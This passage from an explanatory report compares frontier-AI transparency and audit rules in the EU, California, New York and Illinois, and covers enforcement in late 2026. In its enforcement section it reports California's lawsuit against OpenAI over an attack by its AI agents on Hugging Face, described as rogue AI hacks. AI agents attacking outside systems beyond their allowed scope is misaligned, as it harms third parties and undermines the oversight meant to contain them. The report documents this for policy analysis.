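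Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). They must also hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

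Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm MS Law Group explained that auditors must evaluate whether a company complies with its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. Companies must publish summaries of the audits. A reader could learn from these summaries whether the developer followed its own procedure before calling a model safe, which no outsider can establish from a system card.

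An audit of compliance can only hold a developer to what its framework requires. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an auditor could have asked for the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and might have objected that two virology scores were above the rule-out cut-off. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group use "holistic judgment", so an auditor could confirm that the group had met and considered the evidence but could hardly call its verdict on o3 a breach. Developers may therefore have a reason to write vaguer frameworks before 2028. A clean audit also wouldn't show that a negative verdict was true, because the procedure the developer followed could itself be weak.

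### One sentence under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer writes that "the model does not meet the threshold" and releases the model in every jurisdiction.

| Rules | What must accompany the sentence | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55(1) | A model evaluation and risk assessment, with no set wording for a verdict | No publication duty in this article |
| EU Code, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | A justification with margins, failure conditions, relevant results, elicitation and sample outputs | The AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary |
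| California, section 22757.12(c)(2) | Summaries of the assessments, the results, outside involvement and other steps under the framework | The public |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably much the same as in California | The public |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Summaries of risk assessments, and an annual audit of compliance | The public sees both summaries; the auditor checks compliance |

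None of these rules clearly requires the developer to choose its cut-off before running the test. The EU Code comes closest, because a signatory must confirm its framework, including the tiers, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. But the developer may already have most of its test results by then.

### Enforcement by late 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in 2026, so California was the only one of the three states that could enforce its law that year.

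On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack by its agents on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*), far less than SB 53's maximum. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published in September, described a gap that may explain why the state used older laws. The incidents that developers must report under SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

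Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The statements at issue in the suit are mainly about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, not about whether a model had reached a threshold. No court had ruled on the case when IBTimes UK reported on it.

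The case also shows that hedged verdicts carry a legal risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. A developer that has written "we cannot rule out" a dangerous ability can't easily claim later that nobody had thought of it, and a plaintiff could cite the sentence to argue that the developer took too few precautions.
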